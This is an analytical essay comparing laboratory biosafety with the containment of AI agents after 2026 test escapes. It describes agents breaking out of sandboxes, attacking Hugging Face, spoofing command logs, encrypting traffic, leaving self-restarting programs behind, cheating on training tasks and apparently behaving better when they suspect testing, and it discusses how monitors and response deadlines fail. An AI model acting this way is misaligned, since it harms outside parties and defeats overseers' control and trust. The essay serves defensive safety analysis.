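In 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory sent a culture of H9N2, a bird flu that is usually mild in chickens, to a government poultry laboratory. The culture also contained H5N1, which kills chickens quickly and has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, note that the contamination was discovered only after the culture arrived.

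CDC's inquiry concluded that a scientist had probably mixed the two viruses in January while hurrying to get to a meeting. The scientist had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90. The poultry researchers became suspicious when their chickens died, and on May 23 they told the influenza laboratory what they had found. CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July, after they had spent weeks dealing with the anthrax accident in another of their laboratories.

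Nobody caught the virus, and it had stayed in high-containment laboratories except while in transit, which may be why the people who knew about the accident did not treat it as urgent. But the leaders still needed to know, because two such accidents in one agency suggested a wider problem than either did alone.

A laboratory manager in Taipei made a similar judgement in 2021, after a mouse bit a worker in a laboratory that studied the COVID-19 virus. The manager considered the bite low-risk and told the worker to watch her health, but did not inform the research centre's management or the biosafety committee, according to the Taipei Times (2021). When a mouse bit her again, she did not report it, perhaps because she had learned from the first bite that reporting made no difference. She later tested positive for COVID-19.

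### Training, partners, blood tests and reports

After Singapore's SARS case, a review panel recommended "competency based" training for everyone who used a BSL-3 laboratory. Under this approach, staff have to show they can do a task safely, not just attend a lecture, before they do it unsupervised.

Some evidence suggests that experienced people make fewer errors. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people moved liquids containing a fluorescent dye that made every stray drop visible. They made between one and 26 errors per thousand steps, depending partly on their experience. In sessions of 200 steps, a person would make about five errors per session at the highest rate and one every five sessions at the lowest. This doesn't prove that any particular course prevents infections, since practice may matter more than teaching.

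Some laboratories also require people to work in pairs, so that one can notice the other's mistake or call for help. A colleague in Taipei might have objected when the scientist opened the cabinet. A partner might have helped less in Singapore, where the technician also thought the tubes held only West Nile virus, because a second person with the same false belief adds little protection.

Health surveillance starts with a blood sample when someone joins, so that later samples can show whether that person has caught anything since. Staff also have to report fevers, and somebody contacts them if they are absent. Manheim and Lewis describe routine blood tests that found antibodies in workers who had never noticed an infection. Those workers probably posed little danger to others, but each result revealed an accident that no incident report had recorded.

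Protected reporting means staff can admit a mistake without being punished, unless they were reckless or tried to hide it. It works best if they can report to someone other than their supervisor. In the mouse-bite case, the outcome depended on one manager's opinion.

### The anthrax letters and the limits of screening

Laboratories also try to keep out people who might misuse a pathogen on purpose. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He had helped the FBI examine the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later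 found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

If the FBI was right, the attacker was highly trained and fully authorised. The government then considered a national "personnel reliability" programme for everyone with access to select agents, like the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. It could have included psychological tests, drug tests and continuous monitoring.

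The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against such a programme in 2009. It concluded that the burden on laboratories was not justified because there was too little evidence that the measures would identify a dangerous insider. It preferred strengthening existing background checks and encouraging staff to raise concerns about colleagues.

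Psychiatrists who later reviewed Ivins's medical records were more optimistic about screening. They concluded that if anyone responsible had read the records, they would have found enough to disqualify him. But the psychiatrists read them knowing what he was accused of, which a screener would not have known.

Attackers are also so rare that even a remarkably good screening test would flag almost entirely innocent people. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to dangerous pathogens and one of them will attack. A test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent people, and the chance that any one flagged person was the attacker would be about one in 550.

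Since 2012, American laboratories that hold the most dangerous select agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. These assessments are a reasonable way to notice obvious warning signs, but it would be a mistake to rely on them for predictions.

None of the test escapes disclosed in 2026 is known to have involved a malicious employee, so suitability checks would probably not have prevented any of them. Such checks may still be worthwhile for people who could steal a model's weights. Limiting what each person can access is more dependable, because it works even if the checks fail.

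### The decision of June 27

OpenAI's alert was about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. An agent in a hacking test might properly do this to its target, but these agents were doing it inside OpenAI's research environment.

The staff diagnosed the problem correctly, but OpenAI does not explain why they advised that the run did not need to stop. The constant alarms of a hacking test may have made them less concerned. Agents already controlled the package service by then, and two days later they began running their own code there. Stopping the run on June 27 would probably have prevented that, and might have led to a closer look at the service before it failed in July.

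Two groups of staff had now seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the response in early July still didn't grasp its significance. As at CDC, the people who noticed the problem were not the ones who could see its wider meaning.

More training in network security might not have changed the decision, since the staff already understood the technical facts. They needed a rule to stop the test immediately if agents communicated across sandboxes or used a service to get into another network. OpenAI is now developing a list of such triggers and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

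### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

When a monitor of its models' reasoning finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. A new limit gives them another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the run, so the run could continue for an hour after the monitor's finding. Someone is on call at all hours for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI is building a system to end a run if nobody responds. Even so, people may not be able to react fast enough to agents.

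With the new procedure's limit for pausing, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. This is a large improvement, because people who are tired or unsure tend to do whatever requires less justification.

The wording leaves a gap, though, because a true alert can look harmless to the person reading it, as the one on June 27 apparently did. A responder might decide that the agents were only doing what hacking agents do and record the alert as false. The procedure would be safer if it defined a false alert as one where the forbidden event had not happened, whatever the responder thought of the danger.

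OpenAI has also promised to settle who makes the important decisions in such an incident, such as pausing a run, isolating systems, arranging for affected outsiders to be told, and approving a restart. Its August report described this as work still to be done, so it had not yet published names or job titles. The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop, because if the team waiting for the results can approve the restart, it will be under pressure to accept the first plausible repair.

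Anthropic's new monitor for its internal tests blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person if it detects the agent trying to break out or unexpectedly getting online. Because it acts without waiting for a human decision, it avoids a delay like the one in June, but someone still has to judge whether the alert was real and whether the test can continue.

### Dismissed flags and short deadlines

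People can get such judgements wrong when there are too many of them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspect environments, and a person had to rule on each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

These environments were for training rather than for dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic says that problems were arriving faster than its staff could filter or fix them, though it does not say that overwork caused the mistakes. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use during that month and put them back only after someone had fixed them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

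A second reviewer could help if the two work separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses one valid flag in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would dismiss the same valid flag only one time in a hundred. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and mostly agrees with it, the rate will stay close to one in ten.

Evaluators have less time than developers to recheck their work. Irregular attributes its failure to notice the real domain to human oversight and does not blame its usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. But haste contributed to the accidents in Taipei and at CDC, and it would be surprising if AI testers were not also prone to mistakes when rushed. The developer sets the release date, so the evaluator's staff cannot easily take another day. A contract could reserve time for safety checks and bar both sides from using that time for anything else.

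Irregular also plans a clearer process for it and its customers to record the set-up and assumptions of each test. This addresses the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents more directly than any change to the schedule. A useful agreement would state, in a page or two, whether the network is open, who has checked it, what the model is told in its prompt, and who on each side can stop the run. It could also settle in advance how the two companies will share records after an incident, which Irregular recommends.

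Writing the prompt takes some skill. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than state that the model has no access. If a model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it may start to doubt that anything it finds online is real.

### Which practices carry over

Stop authority, handover and written agreements carry over from laboratories to AI testing with little change, because they concern what people tell and permit each other. Anyone on shift should be able to stop a dangerous test without asking the team that wants the results. Some nervous staff will stop too many runs, which will waste computing time and delay releases. But a wrongly stopped run can usually start again the same day, whereas OpenAI had to rebuild a whole cluster after July. Managers could review the number of false stops each month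 and adjust the triggers, as long as they do not penalise the people who stopped the runs.

At each handover, staff should write down what the agents did in every serious alert, which services they touched, and who decided to continue. These records should be kept after the shift ends, and someone outside the team should read them together to look for the same behaviour in different tests. A reader doing this might have noticed the message board by the end of June.

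Other practices need adapting. The best training for AI testers is probably a drill in which they read records of old incidents and decide whether to stop the run before learning what happened next. The June 27 alert would be a good case to use. Software can make some training unnecessary. Anthropic, for instance, is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than they intended.

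Two people should have to agree before anyone opens a network connection, dismisses a serious alert or restarts a stopped test. Having a second person watch the commands would help little, since one evaluation may involve thousands of agents. The equivalent of a blood test is a regular search of old run records, including those from tests that everyone believes were sealed. Anthropic found its January incident in such records months later.

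| Practice | Evidence from laboratories | Evidence from AI work | Use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | One manager judged a mouse bite low-risk and took it no further | OpenAI's staff let the run continue on June 27 | Adopt; someone outside the team approves the restart |
| Handover to senior staff | CDC's leaders learned of the H5N1 about six weeks late | Two groups at OpenAI saw the message board before its leaders understood it | Adopt, with written records |
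| Written agreement on set-up | Merial and its neighbour at Pirbright disagreed about the drain without knowing it | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Adopt for every outside test |
| Supervised training | Singapore's student had 20 minutes or less | No known escape traced to an untrained tester | Change to drills with old incidents |
| Two-person work | Lone work in Singapore and Taipei | Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid flags | Change to joint approval of risky decisions |
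| Health surveillance | Blood tests revealed unnoticed infections | Old records revealed unnoticed break-ins | Change to regular searches of run records |
| Protected reporting | Taipei's scientist hid his illness for fear of disgrace | No known case of a tester hiding a mistake | Little direct evidence, but cheap enough to adopt |
| Suitability checks | NSABB found little evidence that they identify attackers | No known escape caused by a malicious employee | Unproven against escapes; limit to people with access to weights or unguarded models |

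## Where does the comparison with pathogens fail?

Laboratory precautions are designed for slow-moving hazards that have no aims. Officials had days to trace a SARS patient's contacts, and the virus at Pirbright escaped passively through a broken pipe. AI agents can take thousands of actions in a day, some look for ways out, and their behavior depends partly on what they infer about their surroundings. Testers also have advantages over laboratories, such as being able to switch off every agent at once.

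### How fast is an escape?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Accounts of the attack give its length as either two and a half or four and a half days, and both figures come from Hugging Face. The longer one matches the Hugging Face timeline quoted by Schneier, which runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, just under 108 hours. The extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* show that the two and a half days cover only the time inside Hugging Face's own systems.

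The 17,600 actions include the agents' earlier work elsewhere, so the average should be taken over the longer period, which gives 163 actions an hour, or about 82 in half an hour. Dividing by two and a half days gives 293 an hour, which is too high for the average but close to the rate on the busiest day. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of the same document.

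| Date in July | Actions | Per hour | Per half hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | 88 | Getting out of OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 | 1,135 | 47 | 24 | Looking for a way into Hugging Face |
| 11 | 7,677 | 320 | 160 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 | 3,892 | 162 | 81 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 40 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

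OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for pausing a suspicious run would allow about 80 actions at the average rate of one every 22 seconds, and 160 at the rate of July 11. These figures are minimums because Hugging Face could not recover every action. However, most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the figures also overstate how effective the agents were. A person could type commands at the average rate for a while, but not for four and a half days.

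The time between important steps is a better measure. OpenAI records that an agent uploaded the first malicious dataset at 04:35 on July 11. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's server returned confidential settings and credentials. After another 26 minutes, the credentials were on the message board, where every agent could use them. If someone had noticed the server's response immediately and taken the full half hour to pause the run, the pause would have come four minutes after the credentials were posted.

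By then, however, agents had been able to reach the internet for more than three days. They spent a long time looking for an opening and moved very quickly once they had one. A 30-minute response is probably fast enough during the search but too slow after agents find an opening, so an alert about early probing is much more useful than an alert about a break-in.

People with SARS usually fell ill two to seven days after infection, sometimes ten, and rarely infected anyone before they had symptoms. Officials could therefore often find and isolate a patient's contacts before those contacts could infect anyone else. In Singapore, nobody caught SARS from the student infected in a laboratory, even though his diagnosis took thirteen days. The whole attack on Hugging Face took less time than many people with SARS took to develop symptoms.

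Exposure to a pathogen can also be sudden, as it was at Sverdlovsk, but the delay before people fell ill there left time for antibiotics. There is sometimes a similar delay before stolen credentials are used. An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials nearly 19 hours before the first malicious upload, and cancelling them in that time might have blocked this route. Nobody cancelled them because nobody outside the message board knew the agents had them.

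### Defences that cannot wait for a person

A person can safely be the one to respond if the tester can undo whatever happens in the meantime. Odd notes in a shared folder, failed connections and scans inside the sandbox all fall into this group. A few kinds of action need an automatic block before they complete:

- sending anything to a system outside the boundary
- using a credential that the testers did not supply
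- publishing code or messages
- changing the network rules, the monitor or the logs

PyPI took about an hour to remove Mythos 5's malicious package, which had run on 15 real systems by then. Staff who followed OpenAI's new procedure perfectly could have taken just as long to stop the model's run. Anthropic's new monitor would have had a better chance of stopping it sooner, because it blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for a person.

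Ending the run after a forbidden action is caught matters as much as blocking the action. Suppose a monitor catches nine forbidden actions in ten and its mistakes are independent. An agent that can keep trying has an 88% chance of getting at least one action past the monitor in 20 attempts. If the first catch ends the run, that chance falls to 10%, because the agent's first attempt has to get through.

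Even a safeguard that stops 90% of forbidden actions is too weak when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt, about 120 will succeed. If the agents instead try one after another, and the first catch stops all of them, the chance that any forbidden action gets through falls to 10%. Real agents could succeed more often than this, since they can tell one another which tricks worked.

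A closed network avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on judging each action. A monitor is more useful as a second barrier, or for tests that need some outside access.

### A virus does not look for the drain

The Pirbright outbreak probably needed a leaking pipe, heavy rain and building work to coincide. Laboratories can make such coincidences rare by adding barriers. If two independent barriers each fail on one day in a hundred, both will fail on about one day in 10,000. An AI agent can make this joint failure more likely by looking for the weak point in each barrier.

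Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a particular flaw. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and with 10,000, at least one almost certainly will. Pathogens also adapt, for example by evolving resistance to a drug, but only through many generations of blind trial and error. A virus can't plan a route through several barriers or pass one on to other viruses.

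Agents may start looking for ways out of their environment during ordinary work. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" time. The site had no control for setting that time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator privileges, used them to take over the machine, and changed the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied. Both agents received a reward, so training made this kind of search more likely.

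Agents can also combine harmless services into a route that testers may not think to close. In July, some of OpenAI's agents put a small program inside a very long web address and gave the address to a public service that takes screenshots of websites. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from elsewhere and displayed it on the page. The agents read the data from the screenshot. Blocking known dangerous sites would not have helped much, because each service had a legitimate use.

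Repairs may not last long against this kind of search. OpenAI's rebuilt package service came online at 01:16 on July 6, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. An agent reached one less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

AISI describes a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service and tried from there to get into the systems AISI was using to run the test. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Someone who thought of the sandbox only as a wall to keep the model in could have missed this route.

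All these agents were trying to complete a task. None is known to have tried to escape for its own sake, and Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape in the three incidents it reported in July. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched that week never joined the message board. Agents seem to search for a way out mainly because they can't finish a task by permitted means and because their training has rewarded shortcuts.

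Some experimental evidence supports the second cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model without this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents, which involved models trained on a much smaller share of flawed tasks.

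Developers can reduce the risk by changing the model itself so that it stays within its task. A laboratory can sometimes do the same with a pathogen by using a weakened strain, as CDC's staff could have done with anthrax in 2014. But a weakened strain is less useful for some experiments, whereas a model that stays within its task is a better product and may be just as capable.

An agent can also find an exit and decide against using it. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to its cloud services as a "dry run", which simulates a command without carrying it out. This restraint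 probably limited the damage, but testers can't count on it. Two weeks later, Mythos 5 emailed strangers under false names in AISI's test.

### What the model thinks is real

An AI agent may behave quite differently depending on a sentence in its prompt, but a pathogen's properties don't depend on what people say or believe about it. The SARS virus in Singapore was just as dangerous in a tube that everyone thought held only West Nile virus.

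In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, the prompt wrongly stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access. When the model found a working package registry, it concluded that the registry was fake rather than that the prompt was mistaken. It did so partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the registry's identity, and partly because the date was in 2026. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look like a mistake in a simulation.

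Anthropic's advice to write limits as instructions avoids this problem, because an instruction not to access the internet applies whether the network is open or closed. A model that finds a website can follow the instruction without first determining whether the website is real.

An instruction works only if the model follows it. The ExploitGym prompts told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents understood these instructions but spent days trying to get around them. The new wording may also suggest to a model that a connection exists. The new wording should therefore only supplement the network check.

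False beliefs, including the belief in the imagined scorer, also helped drive the Hugging Face attack. Of the 100 agents Wijk and colleagues examined, 25 were interested in resetting their target programs, and some agents thought Hugging Face might host those programs or part of the scorer. If the agents had known how scoring worked, many might have submitted their calculated flags and stopped. The test results would have been worthless, but the agents might not have attacked Hugging Face.

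Models now often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model did not necessarily believe it was being tested in those cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

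The same article gives results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could reflect a great improvement in the model's conduct, but some of it could also come from the model behaving well because it suspects someone is watching. Testers can't distinguish these explanations from the figures alone, so they should not relax the containment because of them.

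A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful if it thinks people are checking its conduct, but if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise, it may attack a real company because it assumes the company is part of the exercise. A more realistic simulation makes the model less likely to notice the test and behave unnaturally, but also gives it less reason to think that a real website is out of bounds. Testers can avoid some of this problem by listing the exact addresses the model may attack and having the network block all others, so that safety does not depend on the model telling real from fake.

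An AI model may behave differently when it is being evaluated, whereas a pathogen behaves the same whether or not the laboratory is being inspected. Laboratories have a similar problem with their staff, who may be more careful on the day of an inspection.

### Can testers undo an escape?

Testers can stop a model, read a record of what it did and rebuild its environment, although in July each of these abilities proved less complete than it sounds. They are still advantages over a laboratory, which can't switch off a virus or read a record of how it escaped.

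OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took over an underlying machine and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29. A developer can stop all its agents centrally only if it knows where they are running, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt its agents.

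Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key and code for using it in the package service's cache, where earlier agents had left them. The new agents used both to create an administrator's pass. The comparison with pathogens works fairly well here, because anthrax spores can also outlast the accident that spread them.

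Some of what the agents left behind was on other people's machines. They had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. According to noze, they had also set up programs that restarted themselves on eleven machines. If OpenAI had stopped every agent at that point, these programs could have kept running until Hugging Face removed them.

Record-keeping in AI evaluations is much better than at the Singapore laboratory, which kept no daily record of its work. But OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the July logs differently. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate commands affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7% of the records they examined.

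How the trick worked may explain the difference. An agent got out of its container and replaced part of the system that carries out its commands. It could then issue one command while a different one ran. In one test, the record shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The log correctly stored what the system sent back, but not what the machine had done. So OpenAI's statement could be accurate and a reader could still be misled.

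The steps needed to set up the fakes were visible in the records, and the agents made no effort to hide their written reasoning, which often described the deception openly. It is still safest to keep a second record, such as network traffic, on a system the agent cannot reach, and to compare the two records.

A complete record can still be hard to read. OpenAI's agents encrypted much of their traffic during the attack, so a simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the key.

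Rebuilding a sandbox is much easier than replacing the pipes at Pirbright, which four organisations had argued about for years. But rebuilding can bring back the same weakness, and it doesn't change what a model learned while the old sandbox was open. It can also destroy evidence, so other testers would do well to copy OpenAI, which preserved the storage of the compromised package service before replacing the service in July.

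No model copied itself out in any of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, which gave the models little opportunity. The models were also looking for flags, and a copy of their own weights would not have helped them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if it had both the means and a reason to copy itself.

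The developer would lose most of these advantages at once if a model's weights were copied to a machine outside its control, because it could not stop the copy, see its logs or rebuild the machine it ran on. This would be the closest AI equivalent of a pathogen spreading through a population. However, the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware to run, whereas a droplet can carry a dangerous virus. OpenAI is adding alarms for unusually large transfers, which might detect a copy being sent out unless the agent sent it slowly in small pieces.

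Effects that have already reached outsiders fall between these cases. A company can cancel a stolen credential and rebuild a machine, and it may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup. It can't recover every copy of a file or make someone forget private data. Even so, a death from SARS or anthrax can't be undone, and none of the 2026 escapes is known to have killed or injured anyone.

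### Security errors or losses of control?

Some people think pathogens are the wrong comparison. They see the events of 2026 as ordinary security failures and think a better model is the penetration test, an attack that a company orders on its own systems to find weaknesses. Before the test begins, the client and the testers agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use and whom to call if something goes wrong.

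The technical evidence for this view is good. Hugging Face thinks the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them. noze points out that one of the most serious steps depended on a shared account that someone had given administrator rights by mistake. Anthropic took a similar view when it first described its own incidents. Dubach argues that 17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI, and separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

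A professional penetration tester would not start without a written scope, and would probably phone the client if they found an unexpected route to another company. In Anthropic's tests, the prompts set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag, and the agents had no one to contact.

Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. Human testers seldom carry on after recognising that a target belongs to someone else, partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. The agents also numbered in the thousands and formed their own organisation, unlike human testers. They created mailboxes, gave one another orders and vetoes, and started signing messages cryptographically after one agent impersonated another.

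OpenAI itself calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". People who see the attack as an early loss of control can cite this description and how long the agents acted against their developer's wishes before anyone stopped them. Anthropic also later gave more weight to its models' conduct.

"Loss of control" can suggest more than the evidence supports, however. OpenAI found little sign that agents had tried to obstruct human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reasons for tampering with records always concerned the automated scorer. OpenAI's staff regained control of the systems once they acted. The loss was real, but it lasted as long as it did mainly because people didn't know about it or didn't understand what they were seeing.

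Schneier also draws a comparison with the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Schneier calls it "also an experiment that escaped the lab" and asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the law used to convict Morris. The legal parallel is weak, because Morris released his program on purpose and OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. The technical parallel is more useful. The worm moved at network speed, like the agents, and spread by copying itself, like a virus. But it had a fixed set of methods for breaking into computers, so closing a few security holes was enough to stop it.

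No single view fits all the incidents. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's environment however the models behaved, so those look most like security errors. AISI had opened its network on purpose, and the harm came from what the agents did once they were online. The Hugging Face attack required both flawed software and agents that would exploit it.

The two views also lead to different predictions. If careless configuration is the main cause of escapes, they should become rarer as testers check their sandboxes, even if models become more capable. If the main cause is the agents' conduct, better models will find new routes through sandboxes that passed every check. A few months of data are too little to show which view is right. Mythos 5.2's low score in the weakened sandbox supports the optimists' view, but the model suspected it was being tested, so the score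 is hard to trust.

Several practices make sense whichever view is right.

| Practice | Value if these were security errors | Value if these were losses of control |
|---|---|---|
| Check the isolation before each run | Finds open connections and bad settings | Closes routes that a searching agent would try |
| Block outside actions before they complete | Limits the damage from an unknown flaw | Still works when an agent ignores its instructions |
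| Keep a record that the agent cannot reach | Helps investigators after any intrusion | Exposes false outputs |
| Stop all related runs together, then look for what they left | Standard response to an intruder | Keeps one agent's discovery from helping the others |
| State the scope and give the agent a way to report a broken task | Normal in a penetration test | Helps with some models, though not reliably |

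Contact tracing is less useful for AI agents than for pathogens, because an agent can do most of its damage before anyone lists its contacts. Telling affected companies quickly is still worthwhile, since they can cancel credentials the agent has not used yet.

The views differ most on whether to run a test in a sandbox that has passed every check. Someone who sees only security errors would be fairly comfortable running it, but someone who sees early losses of control would also want to know how the model behaves when it is stuck, whether its training rewarded cheating, and how much harm it could do if it found a flaw the checks had missed.

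## When should a dangerous test not be run?

Checks and barriers reduce the risk of a test but don't eliminate it, so somebody has to decide whether the result is worth the remaining risk. Virologists have argued about this since 2011, when news spread that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 rarely passes from person to person. Two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. They used ferrets because ferrets catch and spread influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam gave the virus three mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until animals in neighbouring cages began to catch it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5 gene with the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. No ferret that caught either virus through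 the air died, but nobody could safely test what the viruses would do in people.

Supporters of this "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, argued that health agencies would learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses and which vaccines to prepare. Critics replied that a mutation can have different effects in different strains, and that few countries sequence bird flu quickly enough to act on a warning. The NSABB first asked for the papers to appear without their methods, but in March 2012 it accepted full publication of revised versions.

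### Two estimates, millions of times apart

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. American records showed four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years of BSL-3 work, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They assumed a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplied together, these figures give roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research. Such a pandemic could kill millions of people or more than a billion, so they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

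The estimate is based on only four infections, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. None of the four involved influenza.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the average BSL-3 laboratory was the wrong comparison because his own had sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs at hand. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that his work would lead to onward spread less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures implies a pandemic about once in 10,000 years, so the estimates differed by a factor of more than three million.

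Fouchier was right that extra precautions matter, but an estimate of more than twice the age of the universe is hard to take literally. The estimate depends on the precautions failing independently and on staff knowing what they are handling. The poultry researchers who received CDC's contaminated culture in 2014 did not know it contained H5N1, and a mistake like that can defeat several precautions at once.

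In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers to pause existing work. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such projects individually before funding them. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. The office missed that deadline in September 2025.

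### Three questions borrowed from the dispute

Lipsitch and Alison Galvani had proposed a way to decide without an agreed estimate. Their 2014 paper, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment produce valuable results no other method can supply, and that its risk not exceed its importance. It also requires consent, which people who catch an escaped virus have not given. Under the American rules of 2017, reviewers similarly considered whether a safer method would work equally well and whether the benefits justified the risks.

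That gives three questions to ask about a dangerous AI test. Is the knowledge needed? Could a safer test provide it? Do the benefits exceed the risk to people who did not agree to take part?

Cancelling an experiment that would create a new virus prevents the virus from existing, but an AI model still exists if its developer cancels a test, and staff or customers may soon be using it. Cancelling the test therefore protects outsiders only if the developer also holds the model back or treats it as though it had the dangerous ability the test was meant to detect.

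### Is the result needed?

A test result is needed if it could change what somebody does. OpenAI's testing of Astra met that standard. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's release after internal tests found "critical" hacking abilities. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra without waiting for conclusive results from a more dangerous test.

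The case for running a dangerous test is weaker if it would only show again that leading models can hack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that models were capable of such an attack. The benchmarks had not shown whether a model would choose to commit a serious crime to cheat on a test. Testers can often study such choices in a simulation, where no attack has to succeed.

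AISI ran its July test to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, a modest purpose given the consequences. The comparison was useful because a badly calibrated range gives misleading scores, but AISI could have done much of it with weaker models first.

### Could a safer test supply it?

AISI opened the network partly to supply tools and partly to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Staff could instead have copied the likely tools into the sandbox beforehand. Matching a human attacker's conditions without network access is harder, because part of the attacker's advantage is being able to look for things the tester never thought to supply.

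Testers often remove a model's safeguards and open the network in the same test, but they can usually test these separately. They can find out what a model can do by running it without safeguards in a sealed sandbox. To see how a model behaves on the live internet, they can run a public model with its safeguards on, as customers already do. Removing the safeguards and opening the network together exposes outsiders to a more dangerous agent than they would otherwise encounter, so it needs by far the strongest justification.

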